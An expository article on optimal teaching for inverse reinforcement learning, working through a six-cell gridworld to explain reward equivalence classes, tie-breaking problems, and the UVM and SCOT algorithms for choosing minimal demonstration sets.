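# Optimal teaching for inverse reinforcement learning and the difficulty of teaching sequential decisions by demonstration

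## Teaching, demonstrations and reward inference

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The learner watches examples of good behaviour, called demonstrations, and infers a reward function, which gives every situation a number for how desirable it is. In optimal teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward function looks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner can infer it.

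*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) first extended the theory of teaching, which had covered only classification, to sequential tasks, where each action changes the situation in which the next is taken. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) formally stated the problem of finding the smallest set of demonstrations sufficient to teach a task, and proposed the size of that set as a measure of how hard the task is to teach. Recent work, such as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), still builds on that formulation.

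### A task in six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate their ideas on a grid small enough to work through by hand:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | exit (white) | grey | white |
| **Bottom** | white | white | white |

The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. Suppose every white cell, including the exit, has a reward of −1 and the grey cell has a reward of −4. The agent collects the reward of each cell it stands in, and the episode ends after it collects the exit's reward.

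The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the moves), transition rules that give the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, a reward for each state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. The states, actions and transition rules make up the environment. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward.

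With discounting, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9, an agent starting in the top-right cell can go straight through the grey cell, for a total of −1 − 3.6 − 0.81 = −5.41, or go down and around along the bottom row, for a total of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − 0.656 = −4.10. The detour has the higher total reward even though it is two steps longer.

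The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total reward from following the policy from that state. Under the optimal policy, the top-right cell has a value of −4.10. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. In the top-right cell, "down" has a Q-value of −4.10, "left" has −5.41, and "up" and "right", which waste a step against the wall, have −4.69. An action is optimal if no other action in the same state has a higher Q-value under the optimal policy.

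### Rewards as weighted features

In a large task it is hopeless to specify a separate reward for every state. The usual shortcut, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopted for IRL, is to describe each state by a short list of features and let the reward be their weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the vector of features of state s and w is a vector of weights. Abbeel and Ng use the example of highway driving, where the features might record whether the car has just hit another one or whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights express how much each of these matters. In the six-cell grid there are two features, "white" and "grey", and w = (−1, −4). The form is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can be any function of the state, however complicated, but someone has to choose the features.

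With rewards of this form, a policy's return is the dot product of the weight vector and the policy's feature counts. The feature counts, usually written μ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. From the top-right cell, the detour has feature counts (4.10, 0) and the direct route has (1.81, 0.90), so the direct route's return is −1 × 1.81 − 4 × 0.90 = −5.41. The counts depend only on the environment and the behaviour, so we can evaluate the same two routes under a different reward without simulating them again. If the weight on grey were −2, the direct route would return −3.61, which is better than the detour's −4.10.

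### Working back from behaviour to reward

An IRL learner assumes that the teacher acts optimally. If the teacher moves down from the top-right cell, the learner infers that "down" has a Q-value at least as high as those of the other three moves. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown weights w, and the learner looks for weights that satisfy all the inequalities it has collected.

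The trouble is that far too many weights do. With white fixed at −1, any grey weight below about −2.54 produces the same detour, so the learner cannot tell −3 from −100. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes nothing either. And a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one the teacher happened to follow. In a task that never ends, any other constant reward does the same, because all behaviour then earns the same total. (A task with an exit is a little different: a constant −1 favours the shortest way out and a constant +1 favours staying in for ever, so zero is the only constant that excuses everything.)

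Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for every version of the problem they considered. More data of the same kind does not remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the reward remains unidentified even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. Some of the ambiguity depends on what the learner assumes about the teacher. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that constant rewards no longer explain every behaviour in the maximum-entropy framework. A maximum-entropy agent earns a bonus for randomness, so under a constant reward it would choose its moves evenly. A teacher who consistently prefers one move is therefore evidence against a constant reward.

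Abbeel and Ng show that a learner can behave well without having the right reward. If the feature counts of the learner's policy are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies' returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1, because the difference in returns is the inner product of the weights with the gap between the counts. The bound therefore holds for the true weights, whatever they are.

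The main alternative to inferring a reward from demonstrations is to copy the teacher's actions. This is called behaviour cloning, and it treats the task as ordinary supervised learning from states to actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but this gives it no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through unfamiliar streets. Cloning also suffers from covariate shift, in which small errors carry the robot into states that are rare in the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors. Reward inference has drawbacks too, since the learner typically has to solve a planning problem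 each time it revises its guess about the reward, and the guess may be wrong in ways that the demonstrations did not expose.

### The size of a teaching set

The theory of teaching was first developed on simpler problems. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) begins with a threshold on the line from 0 to 1. Points below the threshold are negative, points at or above it are positive, and the learner must locate it to within 0.001. A learner who receives labelled points at random needs on the order of 1,000 of them, because n random points lie about 1/n apart and the threshold could be anywhere between the last negative and the first positive. A learner who chooses which points to ask about can halve the remaining interval with each question, and so needs about log₂(1,000), or 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples. If it is at 0.3, a negative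 point at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005 are enough. Both learners need more points if the threshold must be located more precisely, but the teacher still needs only two.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, made this into a general quantity. Their learner has to identify one concept, meaning a yes-or-no function, out of a known class of them. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples with which no other concept in the class agrees. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept needs the longest:

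td(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

The definition requires the examples to teach the concept to every learner that stays consistent with them. Without that condition, the teacher and learner could cheat, for example by agreeing beforehand that showing the seventh instance means "concept number seven", whatever the instance's label.

A small change in the class can greatly change the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which one concept includes all of, say, 1,000 instances, and each of 1,000 other concepts excludes exactly one instance. To teach the concept that includes everything, the teacher must show all 1,000 instances, because each example rules out only one alternative. Any other concept can be taught with one example, the instance it excludes. Removing the concept that includes everything therefore lowers the teaching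 dimension from 1,000 to 1. So a simple concept can be hard to teach, because the difficulty depends on how many alternatives the learner considers and how many of them each example rules out.

The number also depends on how the learner draws a conclusion from examples, so a teaching set is always defined for a particular learner. Goldman and Kearns's condition suits a learner who keeps every hypothesis that fits, whereas most machine learning algorithms pick one. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) works out teaching dimensions for several algorithms that pick one. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a line through the origin, y = 2x. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the single point (1, 2) is enough to teach the line. Ridge regression pulls its estimates towards zero, and with a penalty of 1 it would learn a slope of 1 from that point. The teacher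 can still succeed with one example, such as (1, 4), but it cannot be a point on the line.

### The teaching problem for reward inference

Carrying this over to IRL takes some care about what the learner is supposed to end up with. It cannot be the teacher's reward function, since no set of demonstrations singles that out. Brown and Niekum ask for good behaviour instead. Let w be the teacher's weights and π the teacher's optimal policy. The learner receives a set of demonstrations D, infers weights ŵ, and follows a policy π̂ that is optimal for ŵ. The policy loss is the return that this costs, by the teacher's own standard:

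Loss(w, ŵ) = w·(μ(π) − μ(π̂))

The teaching problem is then to

minimise |D| subject to Loss(w, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D).

Setting ε = 0 gives exact teaching, in which the learner must do as well as the teacher, and a positive ε gives approximate teaching. The size |D| may count state-action pairs or whole trajectories. These counts can differ greatly, so any reported size needs its unit. Brown and Niekum use "teaching dimension" for the minimum |D| for a single task, whereas Goldman and Kearns used it for the worst case over a class.

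In the six-cell grid, suppose the teacher gives one trajectory, from the bottom-right cell left along the bottom row and up to the exit. The learner can infer that grey is no better than white, because otherwise the teacher would have cut through it. The weights (−1, −2) are still possible, and under them the best route from the top-right cell goes straight through grey. Under the teacher's weights, that route is worse than the best one by 5.41 − 4.10 = 1.31. If the agent is equally likely to start in each of the five cells other than the exit, the policy loss is a fifth of that, about 0.26, so the trajectory is good enough for ε = 0.3 but not for ε = 0.

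A trajectory from the top-right cell does much better. It determines the policy in every cell (ignoring weights at which two actions tie, and assuming, as Brown and Niekum do, that the learner avoids constant rewards when another fits). Its first state-action pair, "down" from the top-right cell, is enough alone. Comparing it with "left" shows how bad grey must be, and comparing it with a bump into the wall shows that staying on white gains nothing. The teaching dimension of this task is therefore 1, whether counted in state-action pairs or in trajectories. A teacher who picked starting cells at random would need five trajectories on average to get the one from the top-right cell.

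Cakmak and Lopes motivate their work with the same observation. In their example, a teacher prefers to reach a target through green areas and can start from three places. The teacher behaves optimally from all three. From one, the teacher must make a choice that reveals the preference for green. The path from another reveals only a preference between road lengths, and the path from the third reveals nothing.

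For random demonstrations there is also a general guarantee. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm comes within ε of the expert's return, with probability at least 1 − δ, given

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories from the expert, where k is the number of features and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 175,000. Comparing that with a single taught trajectory would flatter the teacher, because the guarantee has to hold in every two-feature environment, including very noisy ones, and nothing suggests that a typical task needs anywhere near so many.

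The smallest teaching set is easy to find with six cells but hard to find in general. Trying every possible set is impractical because even a 9-by-9 grid with one optimal action per cell has about 2 × 10²⁴ sets of state-action pairs, and each would require solving an IRL problem. Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations greedily by how much each reduced the learner's uncertainty about the weights, while Brown and Niekum found a way to approximate the smallest set directly. Brown and Niekum presented their result as the first rigorous and efficiently computable definition of "intrinsic teaching difficulty" for IRL benchmarks, and suggested using it to rank common benchmarks.

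"Intrinsic" is a strong word for this number, because it depends on the environment, the features, the starting states, the tolerance ε and the learner. For example, a learner that copies actions cell by cell, without inferring a reward, would need five state-action pairs to master the six-cell grid (one for each cell outside the exit), whereas the reward learner needs only one.

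## The rewards under which a policy is optimal

Feature counts give an exact form to the inequalities that a learner infers from the teacher's actions. Let μ(s, a) be the feature counts that result from taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy π afterwards. The Q-value is then w·μ(s, a), and a is optimal only if

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every action b.

The equivalence class of π is the set of all weights that satisfy these inequalities in every state, which are the weights under which π is optimal. Ng and Russell first described this set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Brown and Niekum call it the behavioural equivalence class, and others call it the consistent reward set or the feasible reward set.

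Each inequality compares π only with a single deviation, which takes b once and then returns to π. This is enough because, by the policy improvement theorem, if no single deviation raises the return from any state, no combination of deviations does either. The six-cell grid has 1,024 policies, since each of the five cells outside the exit can be assigned any of four moves, but a learner can check whether a given policy is optimal with 15 comparisons.

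Each such inequality restricts the weights to a half-space bounded by a plane through the origin. The class is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a convex cone with its tip at zero. It therefore contains every positive multiple of its members and the average of any two members. It also contains the zero reward, which satisfies every inequality with equality.

A set of demonstrations gives the learner only the inequalities for the demonstrated states. The weights that satisfy them form the consistent region, which is also a cone. This region contains the whole equivalence class and usually other weights too. Further demonstrations can shrink the region but never exclude any of the class, as long as the teacher makes no mistakes. As Larian and colleagues note, the region and the class coincide once the demonstrations have visited every state, though this may happen much sooner.

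### The grid worked through

Write w₀ for the weight on white and w₁ for the weight on grey. The teacher goes down from the top-right cell, left along the bottom row and up to the exit, and goes left from the grey cell. Every move has a certain outcome and the reward depends only on the current cell, so to compare two actions it is enough to compare the feature counts of the cells they lead to. (The comparison also picks up a factor of γ = 0.9, which is positive and makes no difference to the sign.) From the exit the counts are (1, 0), meaning one white cell and no grey. The other counts follow by working backwards:

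| Cell and optimal move | Feature counts from the cell (white, grey) | Distinct inequalities from the pair | Angle of the region left by this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left, up | (1.9, 0) | −w₀ ≥ 0 | 180° |
| Bottom right, left | (3.439, 0) | −w₀ ≥ 0 | 180° |
| Grey, left | (0.9, 1) | −w₀ ≥ 0 and 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 | 84.3° |
| Bottom middle, left | (2.71, 0) | −w₀ ≥ 0 and w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 | 45° |
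| Top right, down | (4.095, 0) | −w₀ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 | 21.5° |

For the last row, "down" leads to the bottom-right cell, with counts (3.439, 0), and "left" leads to the grey cell, with counts (0.9, 1). The difference is (2.539, −1), so 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0. Bumping into the wall leaves the agent in the top-right cell, with counts (4.095, 0). Subtracting these counts from those for "down" gives (−0.656, 0), so −w₀ ≥ 0.

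These two constraints are binding, so the class would grow if either were removed. The other 13 inequalities are redundant. Eleven repeat −w₀ ≥ 0, and the other two, w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, follow from the binding pair because 2.539w₀ is no greater than w₀ or 0.1w₀ when w₀ is zero or negative. Brown and Niekum reach the same two constraints. The first constraint rules out a positive reward for white, which would make the agent stay out of the exit to collect more of it. The second makes grey bad enough to be worth walking around.

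The 2.539 comes from comparing the two routes from the top-right cell step by step. Both start in the same white cell and are in a white cell two steps later, so those terms cancel. That leaves three white cells on the detour, at steps 1, 3 and 4, against one grey cell on the direct route, at step 1. Dividing through by γ gives 1 + γ² + γ³, which is 2.539 when γ = 0.9 and 1.375 when γ = 0.5. It approaches 3 as γ approaches 1. Changing the discount factor therefore changes the policy's equivalence class, even if the map and colours stay the same.

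With only two weights, a region's size can be measured as an angle out of 360°. The class is a 21.5° wedge between the directions (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539), about 6% of all directions.

### What a weaker demonstration leaves open

The trajectory from the bottom-right cell, which left the weights (−1, −2) possible, contains three state-action pairs, but the middle one supplies both of the inequalities that the learner gets from the whole trajectory:

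−w₀ ≥ 0 and w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

The consistent region is a wedge of 45°, and slightly more than half of it lies outside the class.

If the teacher's weight on grey is −3 instead of the −4 used so far, the class is the same, because it depends on the teacher only through the policy, and both weights produce the same policy. The weights (−1, −2) satisfy both inequalities above, but 2.539 × (−1) + 2 = −0.539, so they are outside the class. A learner who settles on them goes through grey from the top-right cell. Under the teacher's weights, that route has a return of −1 − 2.7 − 0.81 = −4.51 instead of −4.095, a loss of about 0.415.

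Even a learner that sensibly picks the middle of the 45° wedge gets the weights (−1, −2.41), which are just outside the class, and loses the same 0.415. A learner with weights (−1, −1.1) would also lose 0.415, because policy loss depends on the weights only through the policy they produce. The loss therefore stays constant over a range of weights and jumps when an action changes.

A demonstration from the top-right cell prevents the error, because its first pair supplies both binding constraints.

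Whether the weaker demonstration is deficient depends on where the agent starts. If it always starts in the bottom-right cell, a learner with (−1, −2) follows the teacher's route exactly and loses nothing. A reward belongs to the class only if it leads to the right action in every state, including states the agent may never reach, whereas policy loss measures only performance from the starting states. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also considers only the start when it defines the feasible rewards as those under which the expert's policy has the highest value from the initial state.

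### Zero loss, except on the edge

Brown and Niekum state in a proposition that the policy loss is zero if a learner's weights are in the equivalence class of the teacher's policy and the resulting reward is not the same in every state. They argue that the teacher's policy is optimal under every reward in the class, so a learner who optimises one of those rewards should do as well as the teacher. The teacher therefore does not need to know which of these rewards the learner will choose, and any set of demonstrations that narrows the consistent region to the class would be good enough.

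That is right as long as the learner's reward has only one optimal policy, but a reward on the edge of the cone can have several. For example, the weights (0, −1) give a reward of 0 on white cells and −1 on grey cells. They are in the class, since they satisfy −w₀ ≥ 0 with equality and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 strictly, and the reward is not constant. But an agent that starts on white gets a total of zero from any route that avoids grey, including one that never ends, so walking into the wall in the top-right corner forever is optimal. Under the teacher's weights, this returns −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10 instead of −4.095. The loss of 5.9 is about 14 times the loss from cutting through the grey cell.

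The proposition fails even under Brown and Niekum's assumption that an optimal policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions. Under (0, −1), such a learner moves at random among the white cells until it reaches the exit. Its expected return from the top-right cell is about −8.78 by the teacher's weights, so the loss is still 4.7. The problem is milder on the other edge of the cone. At (−1, −2.539), "down" and "left" tie in the top-right cell, and a learner that goes left loses 0.415.

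Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), again including Niekum, use the same kind of grid in *Value Alignment Verification*. They note that the set includes the reward with no penalty for white cells, although some optimal policies under that reward differ from the intended one. They conclude that being in the class is necessary for a reward to be safe to optimise, but not sufficient. The name "equivalence class" is also slightly loose, because equivalence classes in mathematics never overlap, whereas these cones share edges and all contain the zero reward. A stricter relation would group rewards that make exactly the same actions optimal in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), takes this approach. It groups rewards that produce identical data or identical behaviour, then examines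 whether the data distinguish all the rewards that lead to different behaviour.

The edge of the cone has no area, so a learner that draws its weights at random from the cone will almost never choose weights on the edge. A learner that chooses its weights by optimisation is more likely to, because the best point of a linear problem is typically on the boundary of the allowed region.

### Ways to avoid ties

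The most direct repair is to make the inequalities strict. Brown and colleagues require that

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every action a that is optimal under the true reward and every action b that is not. They prove that every policy that is optimal under such weights is also optimal under the true reward. The proof first uses the policy improvement theorem to show that the teacher's policy is optimal under the new weights. The Q-values of that policy are then the optimal Q-values, which are unique, and every action that the teacher would reject has a strictly lower one. So no optimal policy can use such an action. In the six-cell grid the constraints become −w₀ > 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ > 0, which exclude both edges along with the zero reward.

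Strict inequalities are awkward for a computer because the region they define excludes its boundary, and a solver can get arbitrarily close to that boundary. But multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change which inequalities they satisfy, so "greater than 0" can become "at least 1" without excluding any direction. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses inequalities of this form to find which constraints matter for a related learner, which scores actions directly instead of inferring a reward. This learner assumes that each demonstrated action is strictly better than all the others in that state. If its final weights leave a tie, it may choose any of the tied actions, so the teacher has to give demonstrations that leave no ties.

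This works when the teacher has a single best action in every state. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, a learner like Bharti and colleagues' would have to conclude that each is strictly better than the other, which no weights can satisfy. With ordinary inequalities, the learner would conclude that the two are equal, which is correct but reduces the cone to a lower-dimensional slice. Brown and colleagues avoid both outcomes by comparing only optimal actions with suboptimal ones. But their test requires knowing the true reward, because a learner that has seen only one action in a state cannot tell whether the others are worse or just weren't demonstrated.

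Another remedy is to assume more about the teacher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses, among other models, a maximally supportive optimal policy, which takes every optimal action with some positive probability. If such a teacher never takes an action, the learner can infer that the action is not optimal. For example, if white cells had zero reward, the teacher would sometimes walk into walls, so a teacher who never does must give white cells a negative reward, however small. This excludes (0, −1) and the zero reward. But the learner needs to see each state often enough to trust that a missing action is not missing by chance, so the assumption is poorly suited to a teacher who wants to give as few demonstrations as possible.

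The learner can also choose a reward well inside the cone. Ng and Russell proposed a method like this. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it, the learner looks for a reward that makes the gap between the optimal action and the next best one as large as possible, with a limit on the size of the rewards. Whether the chosen reward is well inside the cone depends on how the gaps are combined. In the six-cell grid, if each weight is limited to between −1 and 1, the sum of the gaps over the five cells outside the exit is largest at about (−0.39, −1). This is on the edge where "down" and "left" tie, because the other four cells gain more than the top-right cell loses. If the learner instead maximises the smallest gap in any cell, it gets (−0.31, −1), which is well inside the wedge. Taking the centre of the wedge gives roughly (−1, −5.3), which is also inside.

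So the zero-loss proposition holds for learners that don't choose rewards on the boundary of the class, or that break ties as the teacher would. For other learners, a set of demonstrations can fully identify the class and still fail to teach the task.

### What should the learner end up with?

The hardest target is the teacher's exact reward. Optimal behaviour in one environment cannot determine it, but behaviour under different conditions narrows it down. Suppose white is −1 and grey is −2. A teacher with γ = 0.5 takes the detour, so grey must be at most −1.375. The same teacher with γ = 0.9 goes straight through, so grey must be at least −2.539. Together these choices confine grey to a range but do not give its exact value. Cao and colleagues learn much more from a maximum-entropy teacher, whose choices are partly random. The exact probabilities of those choices show how much better one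 action is than another, and demonstrations under two distinct discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

Skalse and colleagues argue that exact recovery is often unnecessary. If the reward is only needed to compute an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. The second target is therefore the equivalence class, which comes in two versions. In Brown and Niekum's version, the learner finds one reward from the class, and the teacher accepts any of them. In the more recent version, the learner reports the whole class. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, Metelli and colleagues recast IRL in this way in 2021, which postpones the choice of a single reward. Reporting the whole class seems better when nobody yet knows what the reward will be used for, although an agent that has to act must still choose one.

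The third target is a policy that is good enough, which is what Abbeel and Ng guarantee. Brown and Niekum's policy loss is an average over starting states, while Brown and colleagues require the loss to be at most ε from every state. If the teacher's grey weight is −3 and all five cells are equally likely starting points, the earlier learner with (−1, −2) passes the first test at ε = 0.1 but fails the second. Its average loss is 0.415 / 5 = 0.083, but its loss from the top-right cell is more than four times ε.

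A learner can reach this target by getting close to the true reward, but that is inefficient. Brown and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, an agent that optimises one loses at most ε when measured by the other. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the permitted difference is only 0.005. The learner with (−1, −2) is wrong by 1 on grey. The theorem guarantees that it loses at most 20, but its actual loss is at most 0.415. A learner with (−1, −100) is wrong by 97 and loses nothing. The guarantee is loose because it covers every environment with the same reward, and in some of them an error on grey would cause a far larger loss than it does here.

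The choice of target changes which demonstrations count as a teaching set. To teach the class in the six-cell grid, the teacher must include the pair "down" from the top-right cell, because no other pair supplies the constraint containing 2.539. If an average loss of 0.1 is allowed and the learner stays off the edges, the single pair "left" from the bottom-middle cell is also enough.

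## Choosing demonstrations by remaining uncertainty and by set cover

In the six-cell grid, a teacher can find the best demonstration by comparing five angles in a table, but larger tasks need an algorithm. Cakmak and Lopes choose the demonstration that rules out the largest volume of reward weights, a method Brown and Niekum later named Uncertainty Volume Minimization (UVM). Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), chooses the demonstration that supplies the largest number of binding constraints the learner does not yet have.

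### Shrinking the volume

A cone has infinite volume, so Cakmak and Lopes first limit each weight to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. With two features the possible weights then fill a square, and with more features they fill a cube or hypercube. UVM goes on as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and its feature counts.
2. Draw a large number of weight vectors at random from the hypercube.
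3. For each candidate demonstration, count the vectors that satisfy its inequalities and those of the demonstrations already chosen.
4. Add the candidate that leaves the fewest vectors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the share of vectors left is below a chosen threshold.

In the six-cell grid, the pair "left" from the bottom-middle cell leaves 12.5% of the square, and "down" from the top-right cell leaves 4.9%. Of 1,000 random vectors, about 49 would survive the second demonstration. UVM picks it first, and no other pair lowers the count further. (The class covers 6% of all directions but only 4.9% of the square, because a square extends further towards its corners than towards the middle of its sides. The measure therefore depends a little on the shape of the box.)

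Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on four navigation tasks with three features each. In two of them the agent heads for a single goal, and one trajectory was enough. That trajectory started where two routes to the goal were about equally good, so the teacher's choice between them was informative. With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to perform similarly. In the other two tasks, which have two goals, the learner needed about 8 times as many with random starting points.

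### Where volume misleads

The threshold in step 5 is hard to set because the volume of the remaining region does not determine the policy loss. A large region causes no loss if every reward in it produces the teacher's policy, but even a small one can contain rewards that lead to high policy loss. The best demonstrations left 0.16 of the box in one of the four navigation tasks and 0.0006 in another. With a threshold of 0.01, UVM would never stop on the first task and might stop too early on the second. Brown and Niekum avoided the threshold in their tests by stopping UVM when no candidate lowered the count.

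The count becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. Suppose a task with eight features determines the sign of every weight and the order of their sizes, but nothing else. There are 2⁸ × 8!, or about 10.3 million, equally likely combinations of signs and orders, so a sample of 10 million vectors would contain about one that fits. A sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. Once no sampled vectors are left, the estimated volume is zero and UVM stops, however much the learner still has to find out. Computing the volume exactly is intractable in high dimensions.

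Ties between actions produce the same false certainty even with unlimited samples. If the teacher demonstrates two optimal actions from one state, the consistent region shrinks to a flat slice with no volume. Suppose white and grey cells have the same weight, and the teacher shows two equally long routes, one all white and one partly grey. The learner can infer that white and grey are equal. The volume is then zero, even though the learner may know nothing about red cells. In an example from Brown and Niekum, UVM stops without any evidence about the relative rewards of red and grey, and without a demonstration from the upper-right cell. The greedy rule makes this more likely, because no other demonstration reduces the volume as much as one that completes a tie.

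Brown and Niekum describe this as happening whenever a teacher demonstrates two optimal actions from the same state, but it also requires the actions to have different feature counts. Two routes through the same colours in the same order have identical counts, so the difference between them is zero and rules nothing out. (On a computer, a rounding error can turn that zero into a tiny vector, and then the volume vanishes after all.)

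### Covering the constraints

SCOT does not measure volume. It works from the list of inequalities that define the equivalence class, in five steps:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and the feature counts μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. List the inequalities for every optimal action in every state, scale them to the same length, and discard duplicates and any that are all zeros.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities by linear programming, which leaves the binding constraints.
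4. Follow the policy from each starting state to generate candidate trajectories, and record which binding constraints each one supplies.
5. Add the trajectory that supplies the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until every constraint is covered.

The last step is a standard way of approximating the set cover problem, in which the aim is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. The teacher solves only one planning problem, in step 1, and never has to run an IRL algorithm. The feature counts come from a system of linear equations:

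μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ × (the average of μ(s′) over the next states s′)

To test an inequality in step 3, the program sets it aside and looks for weights that violate it but satisfy all the others. If there are none, the inequality is redundant, and the program deletes it before testing the next. In the six-cell grid, for example, 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 stays because the weights (−1, −2) violate it but satisfy all the others. Only the two binding constraints remain, and SCOT stops after one demonstration, "down" from the top-right cell.

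Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT always stops, since in the worst case the teacher can demonstrate every optimal state-action pair. The proof assumes that the trajectories can reach every state. If the agent always starts in the bottom-right cell, no trajectory visits the top-right cell, so the constraint containing 2.539 is never covered and SCOT never stops. The simplest fix is to list only the inequalities from states that the trajectories visit, although these may still allow rewards that favour a detour through the other states.

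Set cover also counts each constraint only as covered or not covered. In the six-cell grid, "up" from the bottom-left cell and "left" from the bottom-middle cell each cover one of the two binding constraints, so SCOT scores them equally. But the first pair gives no information about grey cells, while the second is enough for an average loss of 0.1 if the teacher's grey weight is −3. UVM ranks the second pair well ahead because that pair leaves 12.5% of the square, compared with 50% for the first.

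### The two algorithms compared

Brown and Niekum compared the algorithms on 20 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, the discount factor was 0.95, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The learner used Bayesian IRL, which samples many possible rewards, and followed the policy that was optimal for the most likely one. The averages were:

| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
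|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVM, 10⁴ samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| UVM, 10⁵ samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| UVM, 10⁶ samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| UVM, 10⁷ samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.00 |

UVM stopped too early in every version. More samples helped, but the last tenfold increase added only 1.8 pairs and raised the running time from 27 minutes to almost three hours. At that rate, UVM would need nearly five more tenfold increases to choose as many pairs as SCOT.

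Ties do not explain all of this. In a second test, on 6-by-6 grids, the teacher always chose the same action in a given state, so it could not demonstrate both sides of a tie. UVM with a million samples still chose too few demonstrations when there were 10 or more features. The number it chose levelled off as features were added, while SCOT's kept rising.

Without step 3, SCOT needed nearly four times as many pairs and the learner was hardly any more accurate. Its successor, HSCOT, which Larian and colleagues designed to choose demonstrations and other feedback across several environments, removes duplicate constraints but tries to cover all the others, including redundant ones. Its teaching sets may therefore be much larger than necessary. Larian and colleagues also report how much of the full list of constraints each method covers. Low coverage could look worse than it is, because many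 of the missing constraints may follow from others.

### Exact teaching and good-enough teaching

For the random baseline, Brown and Niekum drew 20 pairs from the optimal policy for each grid. The table's average of 17.7 presumably excludes repeats, since 20 random draws from 81 cells land on about 17.8 different cells. The table shows that SCOT used only 3% fewer pairs than random sampling, although they write that it significantly reduces the number. SCOT mainly improved the accuracy of the learned policy. To measure the saving in demonstrations, they would have had to add random pairs until the learner did as well as it did with SCOT's.

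If 17 particular cells out of 81 were all necessary, a teacher drawing cells at random would need about 280 draws on average to get them all. So SCOT could have a large advantage in exact teaching.

The advantage looks much smaller when the learner's policy only has to be good enough. After the random pairs, the learner chose a wrong action in about eight cells per grid, but its policy loss was only 0.015. After UVM with 10⁷ samples, it made almost twice as many mistakes, and its policy loss was 37 times as high. This is probably because most of the mistakes left by the random pairs were in cells where two actions are almost equally good. Teaching such a choice takes a very specific demonstration, and a wrong choice adds little to the policy loss.

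SCOT's 17.2 pairs are therefore an estimate of how many pairs exact teaching requires. A teacher who could accept a loss of 0.015 might need far fewer, since about the same number of unselected pairs achieved that loss. The experiment did not search for the smallest set that would achieve it, so the teaching dimension for a small positive ε remains unknown for these grids.

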